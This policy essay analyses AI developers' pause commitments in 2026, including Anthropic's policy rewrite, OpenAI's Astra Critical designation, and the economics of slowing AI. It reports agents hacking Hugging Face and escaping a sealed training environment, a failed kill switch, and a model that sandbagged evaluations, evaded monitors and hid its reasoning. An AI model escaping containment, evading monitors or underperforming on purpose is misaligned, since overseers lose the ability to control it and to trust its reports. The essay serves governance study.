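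### Was the promise ever binding?

Anthropic gives three reasons for rewriting the policy. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And Anthropic would eventually need some safeguards that one company probably could not achieve alone. It cites RAND's judgment that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will likely need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to comply with, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

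Competition links the three. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. RogerDearnaley, a LessWrong commenter, makes a similar argument with numbers in the discussion below *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If rapid AI development has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic does it and a 60% chance when anyone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But every developer can believe that its own odds are better, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

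*The Voluntary Brake*, a critical essay on version 3.0, accepts that the competitive argument is serious and treats it as the problem. It argues that a hard stop controlled by the company itself becomes negotiable once the company takes its rivals into account, however sincere its leaders are. The essay contrasts this with American car safety, where manufacturers certify their own cars but a federal agency can investigate defects and force a recall; nobody had comparable power over Anthropic's promise.

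Anthropic dropped the promise before it became a burden, although critics often say it did so afterwards. No pause had been required by February 2026, and Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses alone while less careful rivals press on, "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because it expected the promise to become a burden. Changing the policy openly is more honest than breaking it in secret, and GovAI considers the change better, on balance, than keeping commitments that the company would not follow in practice. GovAI adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react.

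Defenders also point out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that people who thought it had irrevocably bound itself had misread it. This answers the charge of bad faith, but it means conceding most of the critics' point, because a promise that can be rewritten at will is closer to a statement of intent. The 2023 text also encouraged the misreading by describing its requirements as binding constraints and future updates as incremental except in an extreme emergency.

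Some critics think that threshold commitments took up talent and attention that could have gone into persuading legislators to slow AI directly, for example through liability for harms or limits on data centers. Defenders reply that political support for any kind of slowdown fell well short of what many people had hoped for, and that demands for an immediate pause achieved even less. Testing models and adding safeguards to match did change what companies do, and several laws now reflect this approach. Both sides can be partly right, because the policy worked fairly well as a program for building safeguards but did not guarantee that anyone would stop.

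### Plans that expire before they fall due

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best for the planner when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a government that wants new medicines promises patents to inventors. Once a medicine exists, the government would do better, at least in the short run, to let everyone copy it.

A promise to pause has the same structure. Let b be what the developer gains from making the promise, such as trust, recruits, and rivals that adopt similar policies. Let r be the value it places on the harm that a pause would avert, and c the cost of pausing. In advance, a promise that the developer expects to keep is worth making if

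b + r > c.

By the time the pause falls due, the developer already has b. It will go through with the pause only if

r > c.

Suppose that b is 6, r is 5 and c is 8. The promise looks worthwhile at the start, because b + r is 11, which is more than c. When the alarm sounds, the developer compares only r with c, and because 5 is less than 8, it looks for a way out. If backing out carries a penalty k, the developer keeps the promise as long as r + k > c, so any penalty above 3 is enough. Without a penalty, well-informed outsiders will expect the promise to fail, and the developer may never receive much of b.

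Anthropic's history partly fits this model. By 2026 it had gained much of b, since other companies had adopted similar frameworks and legislators had built on them. But the company says r had changed. If rivals continue regardless, a pause averts less harm, and could do harm if the most careful developer falls behind. Changing a plan because of new information is not time inconsistency, and a sensible planner would want to be free to do it.

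The problem of competition was already known when Anthropic made its promise. METR and Karnofsky had both included exceptions for careless rivals in their proposals, and Anthropic chose a much narrower one. It probably had more reason to be surprised by governments. It had hoped that the dangers would be clear by the time it reached the higher levels, and that it could then coordinate with governments on safeguards too difficult to build alone. This suggests that Anthropic meant the promise it made in 2023 but underestimated how much it depended on other people.

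### What would make backing out harder

The most obvious penalty for abandoning a commitment is bad publicity. *The Voluntary Brake* recounts that on the day version 3.0 came out, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its main safety policy. The company went ahead knowing that such coverage was likely. The rules for amending the policy made the change visible. They didn't make it much harder, because the people who had to approve it also run or oversee the company.

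Employees can also put pressure on Anthropic. Under the current policy, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously and does not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections help if the company quietly ignores its rules, but they help much less if the board openly repeals a rule, because there is then no violation to report.

A stronger penalty would have to come from outside the company. *The Voluntary Brake* suggests that customers write notice periods and audit rights into their contracts, that governments require safety evidence before they buy, and that regulators receive reports of serious incidents. The essay also concedes that outside overseers may not yet be competent enough to hold the power to stop a frontier developer, and a bad regulator could add paperwork without improving safety.

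A developer can also reduce c, as Anthropic tried to do in 2023 by promising to plan its finances around a possible pause. The company went public on November 19, 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). When it announced its delays eleven days later, its shares rose by about 7% at the opening (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This gives no support to the idea that shareholders make every delay more expensive, though one morning's trading is little evidence of how they would react to a long pause.

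### Three delays in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei disclosed three separate measures in the same essay that proposed a waiting period for recursive self-improvement. News reports ran them together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a single delay covering both public release and employees' use of the model. Nolan's headline is about a release, though the article itself says that Anthropic postponed training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leads with the pause in general release, and Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, writes that the company has paused development of its next model. Amodei's own words, which Johnson and StanislavKrym quote at length, keep them apart:

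| What Anthropic held back | Reason given | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | The company was still testing it and strengthening monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
| Pretraining of the next model | Security of the weights and quality of alignment were below the standard the company wanted | At least six weeks, from November to January |

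The pause in general release looks most like a threshold commitment, since it makes release depend on a safeguard. But the July policy only commits Anthropic to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed under ASL-3. Amodei applied a higher standard, the one "that we believe more capable models require", so the company apparently went beyond its policy. He explained the decision by citing that belief rather than a threshold.

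As far as the policy shows, Anthropic could also choose whether to limit internal use. It recommends that the industry monitor or restrict internal use of models that might sabotage their developer's work. In its own plan for that danger, Anthropic promises only to describe its monitoring, its models' capabilities and tendencies, and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. The 2023 policy was stricter on this point because it applied the ASL-3 deployment measures to Anthropic's own staff.

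The training delay closely resembles the original promise, with scaling on hold until security catches up, but the order of events was different. Under the old policy, a model would have passed a test, and Anthropic would have compared its safeguards with a standard it had already written down. In 2026 the company first decided that the next generation needed a higher standard than it could then meet, and delayed pretraining to reach it. Amodei describes the decision as proactive and says that no incident prompted it. Neither of the situations in the appendix appears to have applied, so this decision was also discretionary.

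On LessWrong, a commenter named Archimedes asked whether the delay was real. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models, it could use the six weeks and the computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought the public announcement made such a deception risky because an employee would probably expose it. The company has also made changes that would be hard to fake. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Even if the delay is real, it may have little effect, since Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

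A clear advantage of discretion is that Anthropic can respond to dangers its thresholds leave out. None of the four thresholds in the July policy is specifically about cyberattacks. In April 2026 the company still withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similarly capable. If Anthropic acted only when its written thresholds required it, it would have had no reason to wait.

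The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell when the company has fallen short. Amodei says Anthropic could extend the training delay if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company will judge its own progress, and it would not break any promise if it started training in January after achieving little in the six weeks.

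## How did OpenAI respond to its Critical threshold in 2026?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before any pause was required. OpenAI still had a written promise to halt in August 2026, when one of its models came close to the Critical threshold that would trigger it. The company was already dealing with a serious security incident, so it is hard to tell how much of what followed was a response to the model rather than to the incident.

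### What the 2025 text required

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

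In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

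OpenAI classes a model as Critical for self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example of this pace is a new generation of model in four weeks. A company relying on the speed criterion could therefore go through three or more generations before meeting the threshold.

In all three areas, OpenAI's main response to a Critical model is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt ends when OpenAI has written the standard, whether or not it has met it. A separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but it does not mention a halt. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

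The 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Anthropic had its safeguards ready when it needed them in 2025, but OpenAI would have to work out much of its response when it already had the model.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI held back work on its models in four overlapping ways between July and October 2026.

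| What stopped | What prompted it | How long | What let work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Varied from project to project | Moving each project into a stricter environment |
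| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both of the above | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| Training, evaluation and tool use by the newest models inside the company | An escape from a training environment on September 20 | About four weeks | Training without internet access |

### The Hugging Face incident

The July attack began during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the company's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on July 19. The next day it connected its agents to an intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

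OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at that point. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had rated High, caused most of the damage. OpenAI runs tests like these to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need, and it ran these with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Testing for dangerous capabilities therefore caused some of the harm that a threshold is supposed to prevent.

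OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those observations were. OpenAI estimates that its later monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behavior so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody took it to mean the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

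OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on anything that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff said at a security conference in early August that they were slowing testing while they improved security.

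OpenAI had dealt with a smaller case of the same kind shortly before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed its role in the attack, describes a model built for very long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the usual tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures.

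### The Astra decision

On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded from several days of test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), adding that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first invoked the Critical level as a precaution, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic had taken the same kind of precaution over biological weapons in 2025.

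As a precaution, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and allowed the rest to continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that "a significant number" of Astra projects were still on hold, without giving a figure. Safety and alignment projects had priority for moving to the new environments.

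The company also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. If an alert suggests a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system contacts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

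This is itself a small if-then commitment, with a deadline measured in minutes. Unlike the framework's thresholds, which depend on a model's capabilities, it is triggered by a model's behavior. Work stops unless someone can show that it is safe to continue, which puts the burden of proof where critics of threshold commitments had wanted it in 2023.

On September 1, OpenAI stopped calling the level a precaution and designated Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Under expert supervision, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and exploited them. The threshold refers to "many"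 such systems, so OpenAI had to use some judgment in deciding that Astra had reached it, and it chose the more cautious answer.

But OpenAI was already ending its restrictions when it formally declared that Astra had reached the level associated with a halt. It had restarted its largest training run, on future versions of Astra, four days earlier, and in the same announcement it said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after first saying that it might be Critical.

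### The safeguards that allowed the release

At first, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks, the public version refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections, such as classifiers and monitoring, were meant to catch some of what got through.

To check for a repeat of what happened in July, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in the customer version, attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its best-aligned model so far.

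OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to do badly on evaluations, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

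These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Still, reading the model's reasoning was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had expanded over the summer. The findings also make the perfect score on the cheating test harder to interpret, since a model that can hide its reasoning might recognize a test without showing it. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the findings, and it acknowledged that it needed ways to check alignment that do not depend on written reasoning.

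### Senator Sanders's letter

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and told them to pause AI development as they had promised. He quoted a promise from each company, in the letter that Mowshowitz reprints in full:

- Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures.
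- Meta promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold "and cannot be mitigated".
- OpenAI promised in 2025 to halt further development at Critical until, in Sanders's words, strong safeguards were in place.

"That moment is here," Sanders wrote. If the companies did not act, he and his colleagues in the Senate would.

Sanders's reading of the promises was strongest for OpenAI, which had just said that Astra might be Critical. But Sanders made OpenAI's promise sound stricter than it was, because it requires the company only to specify the safeguards before it resumes development. Anthropic had replaced its promise with a much weaker one in February. Meta's promise would apply only if Meta had judged a model to be critical and found no way to reduce the risk, and Sanders cited no such judgment.

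He mostly cited events as evidence: the attack on Hugging Face, the escapes that Anthropic and Meta had reported, and researchers' use of AI to create new viruses. None of the three promises he quoted is triggered by an incident. But most people would probably expect a promise to stop at a dangerous level to cover a company losing control of its models. If the promises don't cover that, the companies promised less than the public had reason to think.

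The companies came closest to answering in general statements around the middle of the month. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Neither company accepted an obligation to stop completely. Days after the Astra announcement, Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI's precautions but observed that the company was not interested in an extended pause.

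### The September pause

On September 20, an agent in a training environment that was supposed to be sealed got limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error. On September 25, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its latest models, as well as any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public products kept running.

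Some of the coverage confused the reason for the pause because, on the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. The headline of Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the two. But OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to the separate escape on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

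The detection delay had fallen from weeks in July to minutes. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Stopping the agent apparently went less well, since TechSpot also reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

OpenAI considered the escape less serious than the earlier incidents, but responded with a broader and longer pause. It abandoned the affected training run, even though the model's training already penalized such escapes, and planned a new one with more work on alignment. The company said in a statement quoted by Condon that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

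In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI announced on October 23 that training had resumed. After the July attack, the company had closed some of the connections between its training environments and the internet, but kept others for services such as logging and identity checks. It then had its own agents look for weaknesses in the remaining services, and they found a way to get at least limited internet access through almost all of them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story. OpenAI decided to train its frontier models entirely offline until it has safeguards it trusts.

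### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI can make a reasonable case that it followed its framework. It responded before it was sure that Astra was Critical, and it stopped the work that its new controls did not cover. If those controls were the Critical standard, OpenAI had specified one and no longer had a reason to halt. It also delayed the release until it judged the safeguards sufficient, as the framework requires.

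On a stricter reading of the framework, all development of Astra should have stopped on August 7, because OpenAI was still implementing the new controls that day and was still developing its approach to safeguards for Critical models 11 days later. Some training of Astra continued during that time. It is unclear whether the framework required a full halt, because that requirement applies to a model that has reached Critical, and in August OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. The wording could matter legally, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish.

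OpenAI does not seem to have met its expectation of updating the framework first. On August 18 it was still planning the revision, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reported. Two weeks later, it designated Astra as Critical using the 2025 definition and did not mention a new version. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, but doing so was supposed to ensure that it would not have to invent the rules while a finished model was waiting for release.

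The larger problem is that the halt ends when OpenAI has written a standard, which could happen on the day the halt begins. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard or get anyone else to approve it. OpenAI spent weeks on serious and expensive security work, but little of that can be credited to the clause, because its wording might have allowed OpenAI to do much less.

### An incident or a test result?

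OpenAI seems to have responded more strongly to incidents than to test results. It stopped reinforcement learning on all its latest models meant for release because of the Hugging Face attack, but the finding about Astra led it to stop only some of the work on Astra. In September, it stopped training its newest models for about four weeks without any new finding about capability. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also paused some of its training after its agents escaped from test environments.

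The comparison somewhat understates the tests' effect. When the Astra result came in, OpenAI was already tightening its security, so there was less left to stop. The result led to universal monitoring of the model and delayed its release. OpenAI might have taken the same result less seriously in June, before it had seen what its agents could do.

There is also good reason to respond more strongly to an incident than to a test result. A capability test can show that a model needs better safeguards, but an escape shows that the existing safeguards have failed, possibly for every model that depends on them. OpenAI was therefore sensible to stop more work in September than in August, even though the escape did little damage. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework don't account for this kind of evidence, since a containment failure, however severe, doesn't change a model's rating. A policy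 could add a second trigger that requires a pause after any serious containment failure. This trigger could only supplement the tests, because it would take effect after something had gone wrong.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could confirm parts of this account. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated why the models had misbehaved and published a separate report on the same day as OpenAI's. Once Astra was on sale, anyone could test how well its public version refused dangerous requests.

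The pauses were much harder to check, because OpenAI decided which projects were safe enough to continue and did not publish a list of those it stopped or the amount of computing power left unused. It later said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which also covers the company's November proposal for limits shared by all developers. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company could measure the disadvantage. An employee could have contradicted a false account, which gives some reassurance about the broad facts but little about the details.

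Outsiders could not be sure who was assessing the models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

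## What does a continuous brake cost, and how can it fail?

Each of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed an attack, an escape or a test result. A developer under a continuous brake, by contrast, gives up some progress every month, even when nothing goes wrong. Many objections to brakes start from that lost progress, and others from doubt that the brake would provide enough useful time in return.

### Paying before there is evidence of danger

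Amodei wants to slow down, but he has a personal reason to worry about delay. He mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, some people will die because of a year's delay, whether or not the danger that justified it turns out to be real.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy, examined whether the evidence justifies a slowdown. It split the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response.

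The first claim had the most support. In one open-ended safety research project, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. In a simple forecast, METR projected that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

The institute was less sure about what would follow. Full automation might only keep progress going at its existing rate. Models might also keep getting better at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without improving as much at messier work. As of August, Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent speed-up, although Anthropic's did. The institute found the severe risks plausible but hard to evaluate.

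Some of these doubts have since weakened. In November METR found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was falling about seven times as fast as before. But faster progress does not by itself show that a catastrophe is likely, so the doubts about risk remain.

The institute concluded that automation did not yet justify a slowdown. It recommended identifying in advance which kinds of automated research would be severely risky and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. The threshold therefore acts as a fire alarm, and the shift in resources it triggers acts as a brake. Fist and Khan, who wrote a shorter version of the analysis, think concrete thresholds could help people compromise, since some people disagree about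 pacing only because they expect different amounts of automation.

In the meantime, the institute wants measures that would be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be low. Its 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and a data center designed so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing.

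Supporters of brakes have several answers. The most practical is that a developer can sell the computing power it takes away from research. When the company in Larsen and Dean's example cuts capability research to 19% of its compute, the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, which more than doubles the capacity it can sell. Selling this capacity would reduce the cost of the brake but not eliminate it, because the company might have to lower its prices to sell it all and would be offering older models than it would without the brake.

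The nine-month rule comes closer to burdening people only for the danger they believe in, because the burden grows with the speed of progress. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, researchers would be using models about 10 points behind the newest. At seven times that speed, the gap would be more than 70 points.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that the Hugging Face attack and the security failures at AI companies are already sufficient evidence that development at maximum speed is unsafe. The Institute for Progress discusses the same attack but does not think it is time to slow down. One reason to disagree with Westover is that an escape might call for better-isolated test environments, which a company could build without slowing its research much. The case for a general brake is stronger if such failures will keep happening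 because companies are moving too fast to notice them.

Waiting could also lead to crude policy. The institute worries that a frightened public would demand it, and cites a recent proposal to ban AI data centers. Leicht expects politicians without a better plan to shut down a lab or two, or to ban the deployment of new models. He suggests that even people who want rapid progress might prefer an orderly slowdown to a crackdown that came close to nationalization. This is a good argument for having a brake ready, though it gives less support for applying one today.

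Another objection is that a country that slows down will lose its lead. Whether it does depends on what its rivals do, though Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall.

### Time at the wrong stage

A year of delay is more useful at some points than at others. Amodei objected to a slowdown in 2023 on the grounds that researchers could not yet have used the time well. The researcher Tom Davidson makes a similar point in an online discussion. He thinks society has a limited capacity to pause, and that using it up just after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

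A standing limit on compute tends to use the chips early, a defect the AI Futures Project found in its own compute minimums. The earlier example, in which each research cycle is half as long as the last, shows why. The table lists the months that two kinds of brake add to each cycle, again assuming that no research happens during the wait.

| Cycle | Length with no limit | Added if research is three times slower | Added by a 90-day wait |
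|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 0.75 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Total | 11.25 months | 22.5 months | 12 months |

More than half of the compute limit's delay comes before the second model exists. A stricter limit would not change that share, because it would lengthen all the cycles in the same proportion.

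If better models double the usefulness of an extra month with each new cycle, and a month in the first cycle counts as 1, the compute limit provides time worth 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 48. The wait provides 3 + 6 + 12 + 24 = 45, with little more than half the delay. The weights are invented, and the comparison overstates the value of the wait because researchers would still be working with an older model. But if time is more valuable later, a rule that delays AI by fewer months can still be better.

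The AI Futures Project values time later in AI development more than earlier time, because by then the dangers are greater and the AI systems are more helpful. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) also recommends moving slowly through a critical window of capabilities, using a mechanism that governments can adjust as evidence comes in. However, it is hard to know when that window has opened, and a regulator who relied on capability tests to find out would face the same weaknesses as the fire-alarm model.

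Slowing down early also has some value. American companies are not secure against foreign governments, so a slowdown at low capability levels would give them time to improve their security before they build anything more dangerous that could be stolen. A government that starts early learns how to run a brake and sets a precedent for using it again. Davidson accepts that an early pause could make a later one more likely, but he worries that it could make one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it.

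Gan points out that slower progress also means spending longer at each level of capability. Suppose that models at some level carry a 1% risk of catastrophe a month. The total risk is about 11% over one year and about 21% over two. The second year is worthwhile only if researchers use the time to reduce the monthly risk, or the risk at later levels, by enough to offset the added risk. A brake without much accompanying safety research could therefore make some risks worse, particularly the misuse of models that are already available.

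Nobody knows how much time would be enough. Amodei hopes for a year or two, but Lifland writes that getting the risk very low would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, the brakes currently proposed would mostly be useful for giving people time to arrange a longer delay.

### Progress that the rule does not cover

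A limit on one input leaves companies free to increase the others, which is why Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay to have little effect. Even under a tighter rule, researchers could look for better algorithms, and companies could prepare training data to use once the limit ended.

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky described the pause he would have chosen for the world, which covered new algorithms and the production of advanced chips as well as larger models. He feared that campaigning for a pause would instead produce a partial one. For example, a government might temporarily ban large training runs while chip production and improvements to algorithms and finished models continued.

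Such a pause could end if developers found a way of scaling up that the ban did not technically cover, if officials accepted safeguards that looked attractive but did not work, or if people decided that the advocates had raised a false alarm. Companies could then put everything they had accumulated to use at once. Karnofsky thought that progress might become much faster, and the international race more intense, than if there had never been a pause.

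He also described the danger of rules with so many loopholes that they amounted to an honor system. Under such rules, people who worried about the risks might stop developing AI altogether, while those who worried less raced ahead. The remaining developers would then put even less effort into protective measures for each advance in capability.

Karnofsky thought a leaky pause could still be good. He thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress on training runs larger than existing ones would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on hardware or algorithms. He thought a pause would probably be bad if it rested on executive orders, with patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next administration would overturn it. Both pauses would have much the same gaps. His judgments seem to depend on whether the pause would last and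 whether it would signal that the country was serious. He had little confidence in either judgment, and no country has tried such a pause.

The part about accumulated hardware is easier to work out. Suppose a developer starts with 100 units of compute, doubles its total every year, and would use 64% of it for capability research if allowed. A government could limit this research to 15% of the developer's compute or to a fixed 10 units.

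| Years after the limit starts | Research compute with no limit | Under a 15% cap | Under a fixed limit | Jump if the 15% cap ends | Jump if the fixed limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 15 | 10 | 4 times | 6 times |
| 1 | 128 | 30 | 10 | 4 times | 13 times |
| 2 | 256 | 60 | 10 | 4 times | 26 times |
| 3 | 512 | 120 | 10 | 4 times | 51 times |

The percentage cap weakens as the company buys more chips. After two years, the company has almost as much research compute as on the day before the cap began. One of Westover's suggestions avoids this by fixing the limit at 10% of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026. But the longer a fixed limit lasts, the more research compute jumps when the limit ends.

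The AI Futures Project calls such unused potential "dry tinder". It considers the problem less serious for a domestic slowdown, which would probably be short, than for an international agreement that might last for years. A company that has promised its chips to customers would lose revenue by taking them back, which should slow the switch. Switching idle chips, such as those left over during a complete stop, would not involve that loss.

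While a regulator still controls the limit, it can reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps. If a court strikes down the rule or a new government repeals it, the limit disappears all at once. One commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* describes a milder outcome, in which progress partly catches up with its old trend after a slowdown. Powerful AI then arrives later, but people have less time during the critical period, which makes the timing objection stronger.

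If the brake covered more of the inputs, less would accumulate, but the brake would cost more. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, one reader estimated that stopping hardware well enough to sustain a pause of more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, and doubted that the public would support it. Another thought the damage might be smaller if chip makers could sell new hardware for monitoring compute.

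### Telling safety research from capability research

Leicht says that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they also seem fairly easy to game. An auditor can count the hours a chip ran, but has to judge what the work was for.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition of capability work. Restricting the work has to slow AI progress substantially, the definition has to still work if companies adjust or rename their projects, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does meets all three requirements, but Westover and Sheffield look for a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their compute on safety and on giving the public access to models.

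They do not think anyone can draw the boundary accurately, so they prefer to err by counting too much as capability work. They also treat activities that need very little compute as negligible. This exemption makes the rule easier to apply, but it would miss an important new idea that takes little compute to test.

Much of the harm from overcounting falls on safety research. Because Larsen and Dean count mixed projects as capability work, a company with a 15% allowance would have to choose between a safety experiment that improves its models slightly and an ordinary experiment that improves them a lot. Both would count against the same limited allowance, and the second would be better for business.

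The AI Futures Project hopes to avoid the classification problem by making companies publish the research they do with the compute reserved for safety, so that any capability work done with it would also help their competitors.

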